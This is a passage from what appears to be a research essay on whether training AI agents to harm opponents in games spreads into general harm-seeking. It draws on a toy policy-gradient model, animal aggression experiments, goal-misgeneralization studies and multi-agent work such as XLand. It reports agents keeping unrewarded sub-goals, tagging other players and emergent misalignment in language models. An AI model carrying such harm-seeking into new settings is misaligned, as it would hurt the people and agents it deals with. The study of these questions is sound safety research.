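- πθ(aₜ | xₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to action aₜ in situation xₜ, at time step t.
- ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | xₜ) is the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise the logarithm of that probability fastest.
- Ψₜ is a number that scores the action.
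- Σₜ adds up the time steps of an episode, and E takes the average over many episodes.

Training makes an action more likely if its score is positive and less likely if it is negative. The score can be the total reward for the episode, but this is noisy because each action gets credit for everything that happened before and after it. A common alternative is the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same situation. Schulman and colleagues note that using the advantage gives almost the lowest possible noise, though in practice the advantage has to be estimated.

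Suppose A fires with probability 0.1, and a shot is worth 2 points more than holding fire. A's average behaviour is then worth 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so firing has an advantage of 1.8 and holding fire has an advantage of −0.2. It is easiest to follow the update through the log-odds of firing, which are the logarithm of the probability of firing divided by the probability of not firing. Log-odds of 0 mean 50%, and higher values mean a higher probability. Raising the log-odds slightly changes the logarithm of the firing probability at a rate of 0.9, and that of the holding probability at a rate of −0.1. The average push on the log-odds is therefore

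0.1 × 1.8 × 0.9 + 0.9 × (−0.2) × (−0.1) = 0.18.

Each weight that feeds directly into the log-odds changes by this amount multiplied by the strength of its input and by a step size the developer chooses. If the inputs "red shape ahead" and "B is about to lose apples" are both active at strength 1, their weights grow equally, regardless of which one explains why the shot led to a reward.

### A toy model

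The following model is only an illustration, but it can be solved exactly. In each game, an agent chooses between a harmful action and a harmless one. In game i, the log-odds of the harmful action are

s + wᵢ

where s is the weight on a shared feature, "this hurts another", and wᵢ is the weight on a cue found only in that game. Both inputs have strength 1. All weights start at zero, so at first the agent chooses harm half the time. It trains on all the games together. Harm pays in N competitive games and costs the same amount in M cooperative ones.

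If the agent were trained only on the game's reward, its probability of choosing harm in the competitive games would keep rising toward 100%. Developers often prevent this with an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping choices unpredictable. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, prove that with a bonus of strength τ and exact gradients, each action's probability settles in proportion to e^(reward/τ). With two actions, the log-odds of harm settle at the difference in reward divided by τ. If harm earns 2 points more than the other action and τ is about 0.68, the log-odds are 2.94, a value I'll call L, and the agent chooses harm 95% of the time. In the cooperative games the log-odds settle at −L, so it chooses harm 5% of the time.

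We can now work out s. Every update from a game pushes that game's own weight and the shared weight by the same amount, because both inputs are equally strong. Since all weights started at zero, s always equals the sum of the game-specific weights. At the end of training, each competitive game has a weight of L − s and each cooperative game a weight of −L − s. Adding them up gives

s = N(L − s) + M(−L − s)

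and therefore

s = L(N − M)/(N + M + 1).

In a new game with an unfamiliar cue, only the shared weight is active, so the log-odds of harm are just s.

| Competitive games (N) | Cooperative games (M) | Shared weight (s) | Chance of harm in a new game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.47 | 81% |
| 4 | 0 | 2.36 | 91% |
| 4 | 1 | 1.47 | 81% |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 50% (no preference) |
| 1 | 4 | −1.47 | 19% |

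With one competitive game, the shared weight and the game's own weight split the learning equally, because nothing distinguishes them. With four, each game updates its own weight and the shared weight, so the shared weight ends up four times as large as each game-specific one. Harmlessness spreads just as easily when most of the games are cooperative.

The row with four competitive games and one cooperative game counts against the claim that training removes costly harm. The agent chooses harm only 5% of the time in the cooperative game, so a developer who tested it there would conclude that training had worked. But the low rate comes from a weight of −4.42 on that game's own cue. The shared weight is still positive, and in a new game the agent chooses harm 81% of the time.

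The order of training also matters. Suppose the agent trains on the four competitive games first, and then only on the cooperative one. Its log-odds of harm in the cooperative game must fall from 2.36 to −2.94, and the shared weight and the cooperative game's own weight each take half of the drop. The shared weight ends at −0.29, so the chance of harm in a new game is 43%, compared with 81% when the agent trained on all five games together. But the agent has also partly forgotten the competitive games, where it now picks the harmful action only 57% of the time.

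### Stronger cues and the motive to gain

The context reply says that game cues are easier to detect than harm. We can represent this by giving each game's cue an input of strength k, while the harm feature keeps a strength of 1. A stronger input helps the cue twice: its weight grows k times as fast, and each unit of weight has k times the effect. If all the games are competitive, the shared part of the log-odds is then

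s = L × N/(N + k²).

With four games and cues three times as strong as the harm feature, the shared part falls from 80% of L to 4/13, or 31%, but the agent would still choose harm 71% of the time in a new game. With cues ten times as strong, it would choose harm 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected with no preference. More games can make up for stronger cues, since the shared part reaches half of L once the number of games equals k². With the 336 games of GameSmith and cues ten times as strong, the chance of harm in a new game rises to 91%.

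Another possibility is that the agent learns about its own gain. Suppose a second shared feature, "I gain", accompanies every harmful action, and all the games are competitive. The two shared features are then active at exactly the same times, so they get equal weights, and the weight on harm is

s = L × N/(2N + 1).

This can never exceed half of L. After four games, an agent with the chance to hurt someone for no gain would do so 79% of the time, compared with 91% without the second feature.

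A single cooperative game now makes much more difference. Harm leaves the agent worse off there, so let the gain feature take the value −1. Training can then separate the two features, and s = L × [N/(2N + 1) − M/(2M + 1)]. With four competitive games and one cooperative game, the agent chooses harm 58% of the time in a new setting where harm leaves it no better or worse off, and 12% of the time where harm leaves it worse off. Without the cooperative game, these figures would be 79% and 50%. If networks do represent their own gain, a few settings where harm brings no gain could do a lot to prevent general harm-seeking.

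### What real networks may do differently

The percentages depend heavily on how often the agent chooses harm at the start, and a language model trained to be helpful won't start by choosing it half the time. If the shared weight starts at −4.6, which means a 1% chance of harm, the chance of harm in a new game rises to 30% after one competitive game and 81% after four. This assumes that training runs until the agent's behavior settles, which could take a long time if it rarely tries the harmful action. Mei and colleagues give an example, without an entropy bonus, in which three actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the best action started with a probability of 5% and the second-best with 1%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. When those two probabilities were swapped, the policy took more than 7,000 steps just to move away from the second-best action.

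Without the entropy bonus, the agent's harmful behavior carries over more to new games. Mei and colleagues prove that the best action's probability then approaches 100%, so the weights never stop growing. When the agent chooses harm 99.9% of the time in four competitive games, it would choose harm 99.6% of the time in a new one.

#### Depth

Real networks also have many layers. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, studied simplified deep networks in which switches, set in advance, control which paths are active. The networks had to connect several kinds of input to several kinds of output. Parts of the network used for many of these combinations learned faster than parts used for only one, so they produced most of the network's output by the end of training. Once each input had been trained with about 40% of the outputs, the networks also handled combinations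 left out of training.

This supports the idea that training would favor a shared harm feature over game-specific ones, but with two limits. The networks transferred what they had learned only if their weights started small. With large starting weights, they mastered the trained combinations but failed on the others. Also, every combination in the basic task required the same underlying mapping, while taking a bishop and bluffing at poker may have much less in common.

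Depth can also make a network rely more on the game's cues. In tests by Hermann and colleagues, deeper networks relied even more on the easily extracted feature, while purely linear ones were relatively unbiased.

We can see both effects by giving each path in the toy model two weights in a row, all starting at 0.001. Each path now grows in proportion to its current size, so small differences in growth rate produce large differences in the result. With four competitive games and cues of strength 3, the shared path grows at a rate of 4 and each cue path at a rate of 3. The shared path then supplies about 93% of the final log-odds, up from 31% in the original model. With cues of strength 5, the cue paths grow faster, and the shared part falls from 14% to about 1%. In deep networks, we might therefore expect harm to spread either almost completely or hardly at all, depending on whether the number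 of games exceeds the strength of their cues.

#### Amount of training

The number of examples may matter as well as the number of games. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training data. The length of a description is the number of bits needed to state a rule plus the number needed to correct its errors. Suppose each game needs its own 50-bit rule based on that game's cues, while a general rule to hurt the opponent takes 1,000 bits. The cue rules are shorter in total for fewer than 20 games, but for 336 games they take 16,800 bits, so the general rule is shorter.

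Training can still eventually favour the cue rules. If harm isn't always rewarded, they will predict the best move slightly better than the general rule, for example by 0.01 bits per move. After about 1.6 million moves, this advantage makes up for their extra 15,800 bits. So a developer might see narrow tactics after training on a few games, general harm-seeking after training on many, and narrow tactics again after very long training on the same games. Marty and colleagues found that networks moved through solutions in the predicted order when classifying images of digits that also contained misleading colours and watermarks. Their experiment didn't train agents by reward, so the order may be different in games.

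#### Whether a harm feature exists

The toy model's most important assumption is that the network has a feature for "this hurts another" that is active in every game. If harming a chess opponent and harming a poker opponent activate no common feature, there is no shared weight, so training on one game changes nothing in the next. The feature could also be partly active in a new setting, in line with shard theory's idea that circuits respond to similar inputs. After four competitive games, the chance of harm would be 76% with the feature at half strength and 56% with it at a tenth.

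There is some evidence of this partial spread in language models. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of misbehaviour starts to misbehave more broadly. They trained models on insecure code or on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, then tested them on 822 unrelated prompts. Answers tended to be less malicious the further the prompt was from the training data, as measured by the original model's internal activity (average rank correlation −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset). Rewriting the training data in a different format, such as presenting medical advice as computer code, reduced misbehaviour by 52.5% on average.

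The same experiments cast doubt on the idea of a single harm feature. The direction in a model's internal activity that went with misbehaviour was similar after training on medical and on financial advice, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The similarity between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. When Li and colleagues removed the insecure-code model's direction from the medical-advice model, the medical-advice model misbehaved more.

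This is good evidence that context matters, though the effect of distance may be partly an artefact, because for three of the four datasets the prompts closest to the training data were also the most open-ended, which left more room for a malicious answer. The models also learned by imitating examples rather than by beating opponents. The similarity between medical and financial advice suggests that harm can spread quite far between subjects when the format stays the same. A language model that plays all its games as text conversations might treat a business negotiation in that format as another game.

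## Animals that were rewarded for attacking

Since the 1960s, psychologists have trained animals to attack by rewarding them with food or water, the simplest form of harm-contingent reward. The method is operant conditioning, in which an animal learns to repeat actions that brought it something it wanted. In the standard example, described in American Scientist's *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior*, a hungry pigeon pecks a disc that operates a food tray. One delivery of food raises the rate of pecking. If the experimenter disconnects the tray, the rate falls to its original level or lower, which is called extinction.

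A trained behaviour is under stimulus control when it appears only in the presence of a particular signal. A pigeon that gets food for pecking under a green light, but never under a red one, soon pecks only under green. If attacking works the same way, an animal rewarded for it should attack on cue and otherwise leave others alone, just as an AI system rewarded for harming opponents might do so only in that context. But the pigeon learns the difference because pecking under red earns no food. An animal that has earned food by attacking under every light it has seen has had no chance to learn when not to attack.

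### Food and water for fighting

Reynolds, Catania and Skinner (1963), in *Conditioned and unconditioned aggression in pigeons*, rewarded pigeons with food for attacking other pigeons. The same year, Roger Ulrich and three colleagues gave thirsty rats water for attacking another rat. Ulrich and Wolfe (1969), in *Research and Theory on Aggression and Violence*, report that the rats attacked more. Ulrich's group later replaced the water with electrical stimulation of certain parts of the brain, which kept rats attacking other rats, cats and monkeys. Because the stimulation depended on the attacks, the result doesn't show that aggression learned against one kind of victim spreads to another. In another experiment, still running in 1969, people repeatedly shocked a small animal for money.

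Reward also increases aggression in animals that usually lose. In *The differential effects of reinforcement and testosterone on aggressive responding in pigeons*, Lumia, Rieder and Reynierse (1973) took the lowest-ranking birds from their groups. They gave some of them testosterone, rewarded others for attacking more dominant birds, and gave the rest both treatments. Reward made the birds markedly more aggressive, testosterone alone did not, and the two together had the largest effect. Opponents of the rewarded birds made extreme efforts to escape.

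### Outside the training chamber

These results show that reward can make animals attack in situations where attacking is rewarded. Two small studies looked at how animals trained to attack behaved later or in other situations, and their results suggest opposite conclusions.

Willis, Michael and Edwards (1966), in *Persistence of conditioned fighting in a hen pigeon*, observed a hen 11 months after she had learned to peck another bird. She fought a variety of opponents and dominated three of them. She often didn't fight in the stereotyped way that earlier writers had described in pigeons, so she may still have been using something she had learned. But the study had only one bird and no untrained hens to compare her with, so we can't tell how much she would have fought without the training. She was also selective about fighting. How much she fought depended on territory, and she didn't fight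 a cock that was behaving as pigeons do before mating.

In *Conditioned fighting and dominance in pigeons*, Willis and Lumia (1968) recorded which birds in a loft of eight racing pigeons made others give way. They then trained the lowest-ranking cock and the lowest-ranking hen to peck another pigeon in a separate chamber. The ranking didn't change after both birds returned to the loft.

The loft result supports the context reply, because the birds had learned to attack in one place and gained no rank from it in another, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. A bird's rank would stay the same if it pecked its neighbours more but still gave way to them. The loft also held rivals that had beaten these two birds many times, so fear might have suppressed a general urge to attack. A better test would have compared the trained birds with untrained birds of the same rank, each placed with weaker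 strangers in an unfamiliar cage.

### When the reward stops

A natural test for agent A in the apple field is to stop rewarding its shots and see whether it keeps firing. This test can be badly misleading with animals, because many become aggressive when they lose a reward, even if nobody trained them to attack.

Ulrich and Wolfe describe a hungry pigeon that pecked a disc for food while a well-fed pigeon stood nearby. The hungry bird ignored its neighbour while the food kept coming, but attacked it viciously when pecking stopped producing food. *Avian Emotions* (2019), a review of fear and frustration in birds, quotes an account of such attacks, in which the attacker pecks hard around the victim's eyes and tears out feathers. Frustrated pigeons also attack pictures of pigeons and their own reflections. Birds that had received more rewards beforehand attacked more intensely. Another review,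 *Frustrative nonreward* (2026), lists similar links between frustration and aggression in monkeys, mice, fish, cows and squirrels. In several species, switching from rewarding every response to rewarding only some is enough to cause aggression.

Suppose one pigeon earns food by attacking and another earns it by pecking a disc. After the food stops, the first makes 30 attacks and the second makes 25. Frustration could explain most of the first bird's attacks, so only the difference of five is evidence about whether rewarding attacks gave it a lasting taste for harm.

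A 1977 experiment tested two ways of ending attacks that animals had been rewarded for, according to the summary in Behaviorist Book Club's *The effects of two response-elimination procedures on reinforced and induced aggression*. One was extinction, which means no longer rewarding the attacks, and the other was rewarding the animals for doing something else. Both reduced the attacks that had earned food. But the feeding schedule itself also provoked attacks, which tended to break out just after a food delivery, and these could continue.

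Ulrich and Wolfe restrained monkeys in a chair facing a rubber hose and gave them electric shocks, which made them bite the hose. When the researchers punished each bite with a stronger shock, the monkeys stopped biting the hose but seemed to become more aggressive towards other things around them. This resembles the toy model's cooperative game, where the agent learned not to harm in one setting and stayed harmful in others. However, the monkeys' aggression may have a simpler explanation, since the extra shocks hurt and pain by itself provokes attack.

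### Pigeons that made a neighbour work harder

The animal result closest to general harm-seeking comes from birds that nobody had rewarded for hurting anyone. Andronis, Layng and Goldiamond (1997), in *Contingency Adduction of "Symbolic Aggression" by Pigeons*, trained four pigeons in stages:

1. Each bird, working alone, learned that the colour of the lights showed how many pecks a meal would cost. By the end of training the price was 20 pecks under red, 50 under white and 75 under green.
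2. It learned to use two switching keys, one of which made its own work lighter and the other heavier. All four birds reliably chose the key that made it lighter, even when the keys swapped functions.
3. The experimenters moved each bird to the opposite chamber and rewired the keys, which now changed the lights and the workload only in the chamber next door. That chamber was empty, and the birds gave up on the keys within five sessions.

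The experimenters then put a second pigeon in an adjacent compartment, visible through clear panels. At first, both birds had to peck 50 times for each meal. Over 35 sessions, three of the four trained birds never touched the switching keys, and the other pecked them only a few times a session.

The experimenters then changed the schedule so that food came for the first peck after 40 seconds, which often provokes pigeons to attack a bird within reach. These birds couldn't reach each other, but all four trained birds began pecking the key that raised the number of pecks their neighbour needed for food to 100. They pecked it about ten times as often as the key that lowered the number to 10. When the experimenters swapped the keys' functions, the birds switched keys. When the neighbour was taken away, they almost stopped. Two of the birds had to make two, three and finally five pecks for each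 change, and they still imposed the 100-peck requirement about as often as before.

The birds gained nothing from any of this, which makes it look like harm for its own sake, but they also lost no food. The 40-second wait left them time to spare, and they collected food at the maximum rate throughout. Under the earlier schedule, any time spent on the switching keys would have delayed their next meal. The new schedule may therefore have mattered partly because it let the birds do harm without losing food, as well as because it made them aggressive.

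A follow-up with one of the four birds makes its aim even less clear. The experimenters reversed the neighbour's colours, so that green now meant 10 pecks and red meant 100. At first the bird kept turning its neighbour's lights green, although this now made the neighbour's work easier. It then worked alone under the new colours for one 80-minute session, and over the following sessions it came to prefer red. The bird seems to have been giving its neighbour whichever light had meant hard work in its own experience. How much the bird pecked showed no relation to how often the neighbour got fed.

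The argument that rewarding harm builds a general tendency starts with a network that represents the opponent's loss. The pigeon didn't need such a representation, or at least not a good one. It took a signal it had learned to avoid and used it against another bird, in a situation it had never trained in. An artificial agent might do something similar if it had learned that a flashing border means it is about to freeze, and could later make the border flash for someone else. It would still need a reason to do so, and the pigeons' reason probably came from an existing readiness to attack.

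### Mice that work for a fight

More recent experiments offer the attack as the reward, rather than rewarding the animal for attacking. In one, described in *A critical role for cortical amygdala circuitry in shaping social encounters* (2023), a mouse had eight chances a day for 16 days to press a lever. Each press opened a door for 12 seconds and let in a subordinate mouse of the same sex. A second lever did nothing, which helped the researchers tell whether a mouse wanted the visitor or was just restless.

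*Attack Repertoires in Outbred Male CD1-Mice Are Associated with Nucleus Accumbens Neuroligin-2* (2026) reports on 35 male mice that could press for access to a younger, subordinate intruder. Over seven days, they pressed more often and more quickly, and they attacked more. *Translational models of adaptive and excessive fighting* (2019), a review, reports that insects, fish and reptiles will also work for the chance to attack an opponent. In mice, blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward, disrupts their efforts to get a fight they expect.

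Some of the pressing may be for company rather than a fight. *Operant social self-administration in male CD1 mice* (2024) compares males of the same strain pressing for a cagemate with males pressing for an empty chamber. To isolate the appeal of attacking, one would also want to test mice with a visitor they could see and smell through a mesh but not bite.

If attacking has become rewarding for these mice, earlier victories could be the cause. The review describes winning as a positive experience that strengthens later fighting, and the mice have usually won many fights. For *The Urge to Fight* (2018), researchers put a new intruder into each male's home cage every day until the male reliably delivered 30 bites within a minute, over seven sessions. They then measured how hard he would work for a fight. The males in the 2026 experiment had three days of similar encounters, but the researchers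 also used these to select only the aggressive mice. Mice could have passed whether they enjoyed attacking from the start or came to enjoy it by winning.

No one fed these mice for attacking, either. The experiments show that attacking can be a reward. They don't show that rewarding attacks with something else, such as food, makes attacking a reward, which is the claim relevant to competitive training. Researchers could test that claim by feeding one group of mice for attacking a weaker mouse and another group for pressing a lever while the weaker mouse was present. Both groups would then get a lever that produced an intruder and no food. If the first group worked harder for the intruder, the food would have taught them to want the fight.

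Even in mice that want to fight, cues govern when they seek a fight. The review contrasts trained fight-seeking with ordinary territorial aggression, which depends on the smell of a rival. The trained mice respond to learned signals in the chamber, and their interest in fighting doesn't suppress other behaviour such as sex. Showing that an agent attacks only on cue therefore wouldn't prove that it has no appetite for attacking.

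### What a network trained from scratch lacks

The animals in these experiments already knew how to fight. According to the review of fighting in mice, the circuits for fighting evolved separately in several groups of animals and are also influenced by a shared reward system. The small networks in Gathering started with no such circuitry. When the apples run out, they feel no frustration that could lead them to attack a neighbour, and their only reward for a successful hit is the number the designer assigns. Pretrained language models are a different case because they have already learned from human text.

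For this reason, the most alarming animal findings are the least likely to carry over to networks. The attacks that follow lost rewards, the pigeons' treatment of their neighbours and the mice's lever-pressing all seem to draw on inherited aggression. The more ordinary findings should carry over, namely that reward makes attacks more frequent and that signals can come to control them. Networks are also better subjects for the experiment because they have no inborn aggression. If A kept freezing B long after the shots had stopped earning reward, frustration couldn't be the explanation, and the cause would have to be something that training had produced.

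Inherited aggression supports the worry in one way. *Frustrative nonreward* notes that aggression across species is commonly related to competition for resources and mates. If animals that enjoyed attacking rivals won more of both, then competition produced an appetite for harm over many generations. Evolution could change what animals find rewarding, but in ordinary reinforcement learning the designer fixes the reward and training changes only the policy. The nearest artificial equivalent would be a scheme that keeps the agents that beat their rivals and lets their internal rewards vary from one generation to the next. An agent that happened to get an internal point for each hit would learn to use the beam sooner than the others, and where hitting rivals helped it win, its descendants would inherit that reward.

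## Small game-playing networks: which rewarded sub-goals spread

Freezing B is only a sub-goal for agent A, a way to get more apples. If networks drop a sub-goal once it no longer leads to reward, we have less reason to worry that A will keep hurting others outside the game. Researchers have tested this on small networks trained from scratch, though the sub-goals involved keys rather than harm.

### Keys with nothing to open

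In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents in mazes that contained keys and chests. An agent picked up a key by walking over it, and opening a chest used up one key. Only opening chests earned reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

For example, the agent needs every key in a maze with four keys and eight chests, but only half of them in a maze with eight keys and four chests. In the test mazes, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. They seem to have learned to collect as many keys as possible and visit chests occasionally. The team suggests that this was easier to learn than the intended goal because agents collect keys more often than they open chests, and the two were correlated during training.

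This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. Keys are a means to opening chests, roughly as freezing B is a means to getting apples. The agent kept pursuing a sub-goal that training had rewarded after it stopped being useful, so the result supports the worry about harm.

This support is weaker than it first appears, though, because the agent loses only time by collecting surplus keys. With the team's discount factor of 0.999 per step, a 50-step detour lowers the value of the remaining chests by about 5%. An agent that accepts a 5% loss to collect keys might not give up two apples to freeze B. The team also doesn't report how many surplus keys the agents took.

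The test mazes also looked like the training mazes, so habit could explain the result as well as a goal could. The game displays the keys an agent is carrying in the top right corner of the screen, and agents occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach those pictures, leaving chests unopened. This points towards habit, because an agent that valued being able to open chests would have no reason to chase a picture of a key it already had. The behaviour that spread was probably an attraction to anything that looks like a key. The equivalent for A would be an urge to fire at red shapes, whether or not this hurt anyone.

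### How many counterexamples training needs

The same team trained agents on CoinRun, a game where the player runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the team moved it, the agents mostly ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this mistake, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for agents to pursue coins anywhere.

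Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then varied the size of the region where the cheese could appear. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

If A resembles the CoinRun agents, a few fields where A loses apples by freezing B could prevent a lasting habit of harm. The toy model gave a similar result when the network had a separate feature for its own gain. Coins and apples are both easy to see, so they are good candidates for such a feature.

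*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows when rare counterexamples can fail to correct a wrong goal. A level is "distinguishing" if pursuing the wrong goal there can lower the agent's reward. Let α be the share of training levels that are distinguishing, and suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training ends with an average return within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, an agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still meet that training standard. For example, suppose freezing B reduces A's reward in 1% of A's fields, and training gets within 0.02 of the best average. Freezing B everywhere loses at most 0.01 on average, so training can end without removing the habit. The theorem proves only that this can happen and doesn't estimate how often it does.

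The proposed alternative is to let an adversary choose the levels. It looks for those with the highest regret, which is the gap between the agent's score and the best score it could have achieved. If A kept freezing B even when this lowered A's own score, the adversary would keep choosing the fields where freezing lowered it most. An agent whose worst-case regret is below ε is within ε of the best return on any mix of the available levels. In grid-world experiments, regret-based training methods were more robust than ordinary training, but agents still sometimes learned the wrong goal.

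This can't help in a strictly zero-sum two-player game, because no level can distinguish wanting to win from wanting the opponent to lose.

### What later training leaves behind

Developers often train a system on one task after another, so it also matters whether a goal learned in an early task persists through later ones. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained most of the agents to find a different object, with each stage lasting 3 million steps. Finally, they tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, including some with colours or shapes it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first.

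For each agent, a single score per object was enough to predict, for about 90% of the object pairs left out of the fitting, which of the two the agent would reach more often. After the second stage, the agents still valued features of their first goal, even when the second goal didn't share them.

The second-stage mazes in this comparison contained only the new object, so training never penalised an agent for going to the old one. Similarly, if a developer trains a model on fighting games and then on solitary puzzles, the puzzle training never penalises the model for hurting anyone, because it has no chance to do so.

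Brown and Young also found that an agent's existing values can make it learn new ones less strongly. When an agent learned to find one red object and then another, it came to value red more, but it valued the second object's shape much less than it would have if red had been new. If the same happens with opponents, the order of training could protect against spite. Suppose A first learns to collect apples alone and meets B only later. Apples already predict reward by then, so A should come to value B's losses less than if it had learned about both together. This is still a guess because Brown and Young's mazes had no opponents, but researchers could easily test it.

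It's harder to say which feature a network will pick up. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It followed colour, choosing the gem 89% of the time. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour. Since the results differed between two such similar tasks, nobody can safely predict from first principles whether A will learn to seek red shapes, apples or harm.

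### Inside a network that looks for cheese

Researchers can't always tell a habit from a goal by behaviour alone, so some have looked inside the networks. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of Langosco's cheese-finding networks, which had 3.5 million weights and had trained on mazes with cheese in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. Turner, who proposed the shaping account, supervised the project.

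The team put the cheese elsewhere and tested the network in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. The network reached the cheese in about 71% of them, so it sought cheese well beyond the region where training had rewarded it for doing so. Networks trained with the cheese only in the top right square, or only in the top right 2 × 2 squares, did not pursue cheese outside the corner region.

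Whether the network went for the cheese depended on the maze. Always guessing that it would was right 71.4% of the time, while a statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The network was less likely to pursue distant cheese. Even after the team accounted for the number of steps to the cheese, the network was more likely to pursue cheese that was close in a straight line, although that distance is of little use to an agent that can't go through walls.

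The team examined 128 channels halfway through the network, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that works like a rough map. In eleven of them, the high values followed the position of the cheese. To test whether these channels affected behaviour, the team copied their values from one maze into the network while it was solving another. This changed the most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

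The researchers could also steer the network by hand. Raising a single value in one channel, out of 32,768 in that layer, often made the network head for the corresponding part of the maze. This worked less well for places far from the usual route to the corner. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any of the edits, which suggests that they hadn't found all of the network's cheese-seeking circuits.

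Another edit shows how hard it is to infer a network's goals from such experiments. The team recorded how the network's activity changed when they added cheese to a maze, then subtracted that change as the network ran. The network mostly ignored the cheese. But in most of the mazes they examined, subtracting the change had the same effect as hiding the cheese from view, and adding it did not make the network pursue cheese more. The team may have found where the network represents the cheese rather than what makes it move toward the cheese.

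This network provides evidence for both sides of the argument about harm. It pursued a rewarded object in places where the object had never been during training, which we would not expect from the context reply if context meant the exact layout of the game. But visual proximity affected the pursuit, and the network also kept its old habit of heading for the corner. By analogy, A might attack strangers in unfamiliar fields when they come close and ignore them otherwise.

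### Wrestlers, tag and new partners

The agents above had no opponents. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated bodies to wrestle each other. In its sumo game, an agent won 1,000 points for knocking its opponent over or pushing it out of the ring, and the loser lost 1,000. Humanoid wrestlers learned to hold a stable stance and butt opponents with their heads.

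The team then removed the opponent and exposed a humanoid wrestler to gusts of wind. In the weakest wind, it stayed up for an average of 372 steps, compared with 179 for a humanoid that had learned to walk without an opponent. In the strongest wind, the averages were 123 and 95. The comparison somewhat favors the wrestler, because a walking body is easier to knock over than one standing still, but the wrestler's balance clearly transferred. The test couldn't show whether a tendency to knock others over also transferred, because nobody else was in the ring.

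Both wrestlers got −1,000 for a draw, so the game wasn't strictly zero-sum. The opponent of a winning wrestler also got −1,000, so an agent that cared only about lowering its opponent's score would value a draw as much as a win. Training rewarded only wins and would have worked against such pure spite. It would have done much less against milder spite, since an agent that counts each point its opponent gets as half a point lost still prefers a win (worth 1,500) to a draw (−500) or a loss (−1,500). Researchers could test for this milder spite by putting a wrestler in a ring with a harmless bystander and rewarding the wrestler only for staying upright.

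DeepMind's XLand project came closer to such a test. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) trained agents on hundreds of thousands of generated games in a simulated 3D world. The games ranged from fully competitive to fully cooperative. Some players had a gadget that could tag another player, which removed that player for three seconds and sent it back to its starting point. Each agent saw its own goal but not the others'.

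The trained agents tagged players who were holding an object relevant to the agents' own goal, whatever those players were trying to do. This harmful tactic spread across many games and may sometimes have hit players who were no threat. But its trigger was narrow, since the agent had something to gain from the object. The team does not describe agents tagging players who held nothing the agents needed.

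Two other games allow a better comparison. In one, an agent could use either of two equally convenient spheres, but using one of them brought it into conflict with another player. As training went on, agents increasingly chose the sphere that avoided conflict, although this didn't raise their average score in that game. Spiteful agents should have chosen the other sphere more often. However, the agents may have learned to go for objects that nobody else was handling, which wouldn't require goodwill.

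The other game was a version of Chicken. Agents became more cooperative with copies of themselves during training but tended to dominate much less trained versions of themselves. The team attributes this to cooperation needing a capable partner. The pattern also fits an agent that harms others only when they are weak enough that it gains from doing so.

XLand's results are what we would expect if mixing cooperative and competitive games limits the spread of harm. They can't confirm this, because the team didn't train a comparison group on competitive games alone. A direct test would compare agents trained only on competitive games with agents trained on the mixture, giving each agent a tagging gadget and a goal unrelated to the other player, such as standing near a purple pyramid. If the first group tagged the other player more often, even when this delayed them, competitive training would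 be the likely cause.

In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) built over 80 tests of how agents treat unfamiliar partners and rivals. The tests change the other players but keep the game the agent trained on, so they can't show whether harm spreads from one game to another. Even so, many agents that did well in training did badly with new partners.

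Melting Pot measures how the tested agents affect the other players' scores. Those players generally earned more alongside agents trained on the group's average reward than alongside agents trained on their own reward. But a selfish agent may lower others' scores because it profits from doing so, or because it is clumsy. The team excluded zero-sum games from this analysis because in those games the tested agents can do better only if the others do worse. Neither Melting Pot nor the sumo experiments isolated harm that brings the agent no gain.

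### Finding the opponent's loss in a network

The argument for general harm-seeking depends on the network representing B's loss separately from A's prospects. Stooke and colleagues examined what their XLand agent represented and found clear signals for whether it was holding an object and whether it was currently earning reward, although it never observed its reward directly. They found no information about the parts of its goal that it wasn't pursuing at the time. An agent this focused on its current task might not keep track of another player's losses unless they helped it score. The XLand agent also failed a game in which it had to lead another player to a particular floor, though it learned to do this after 30 minutes of extra training. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how a network plans its moves in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, but Sokoban has only one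 player, so the network has no opponent's losses to represent.

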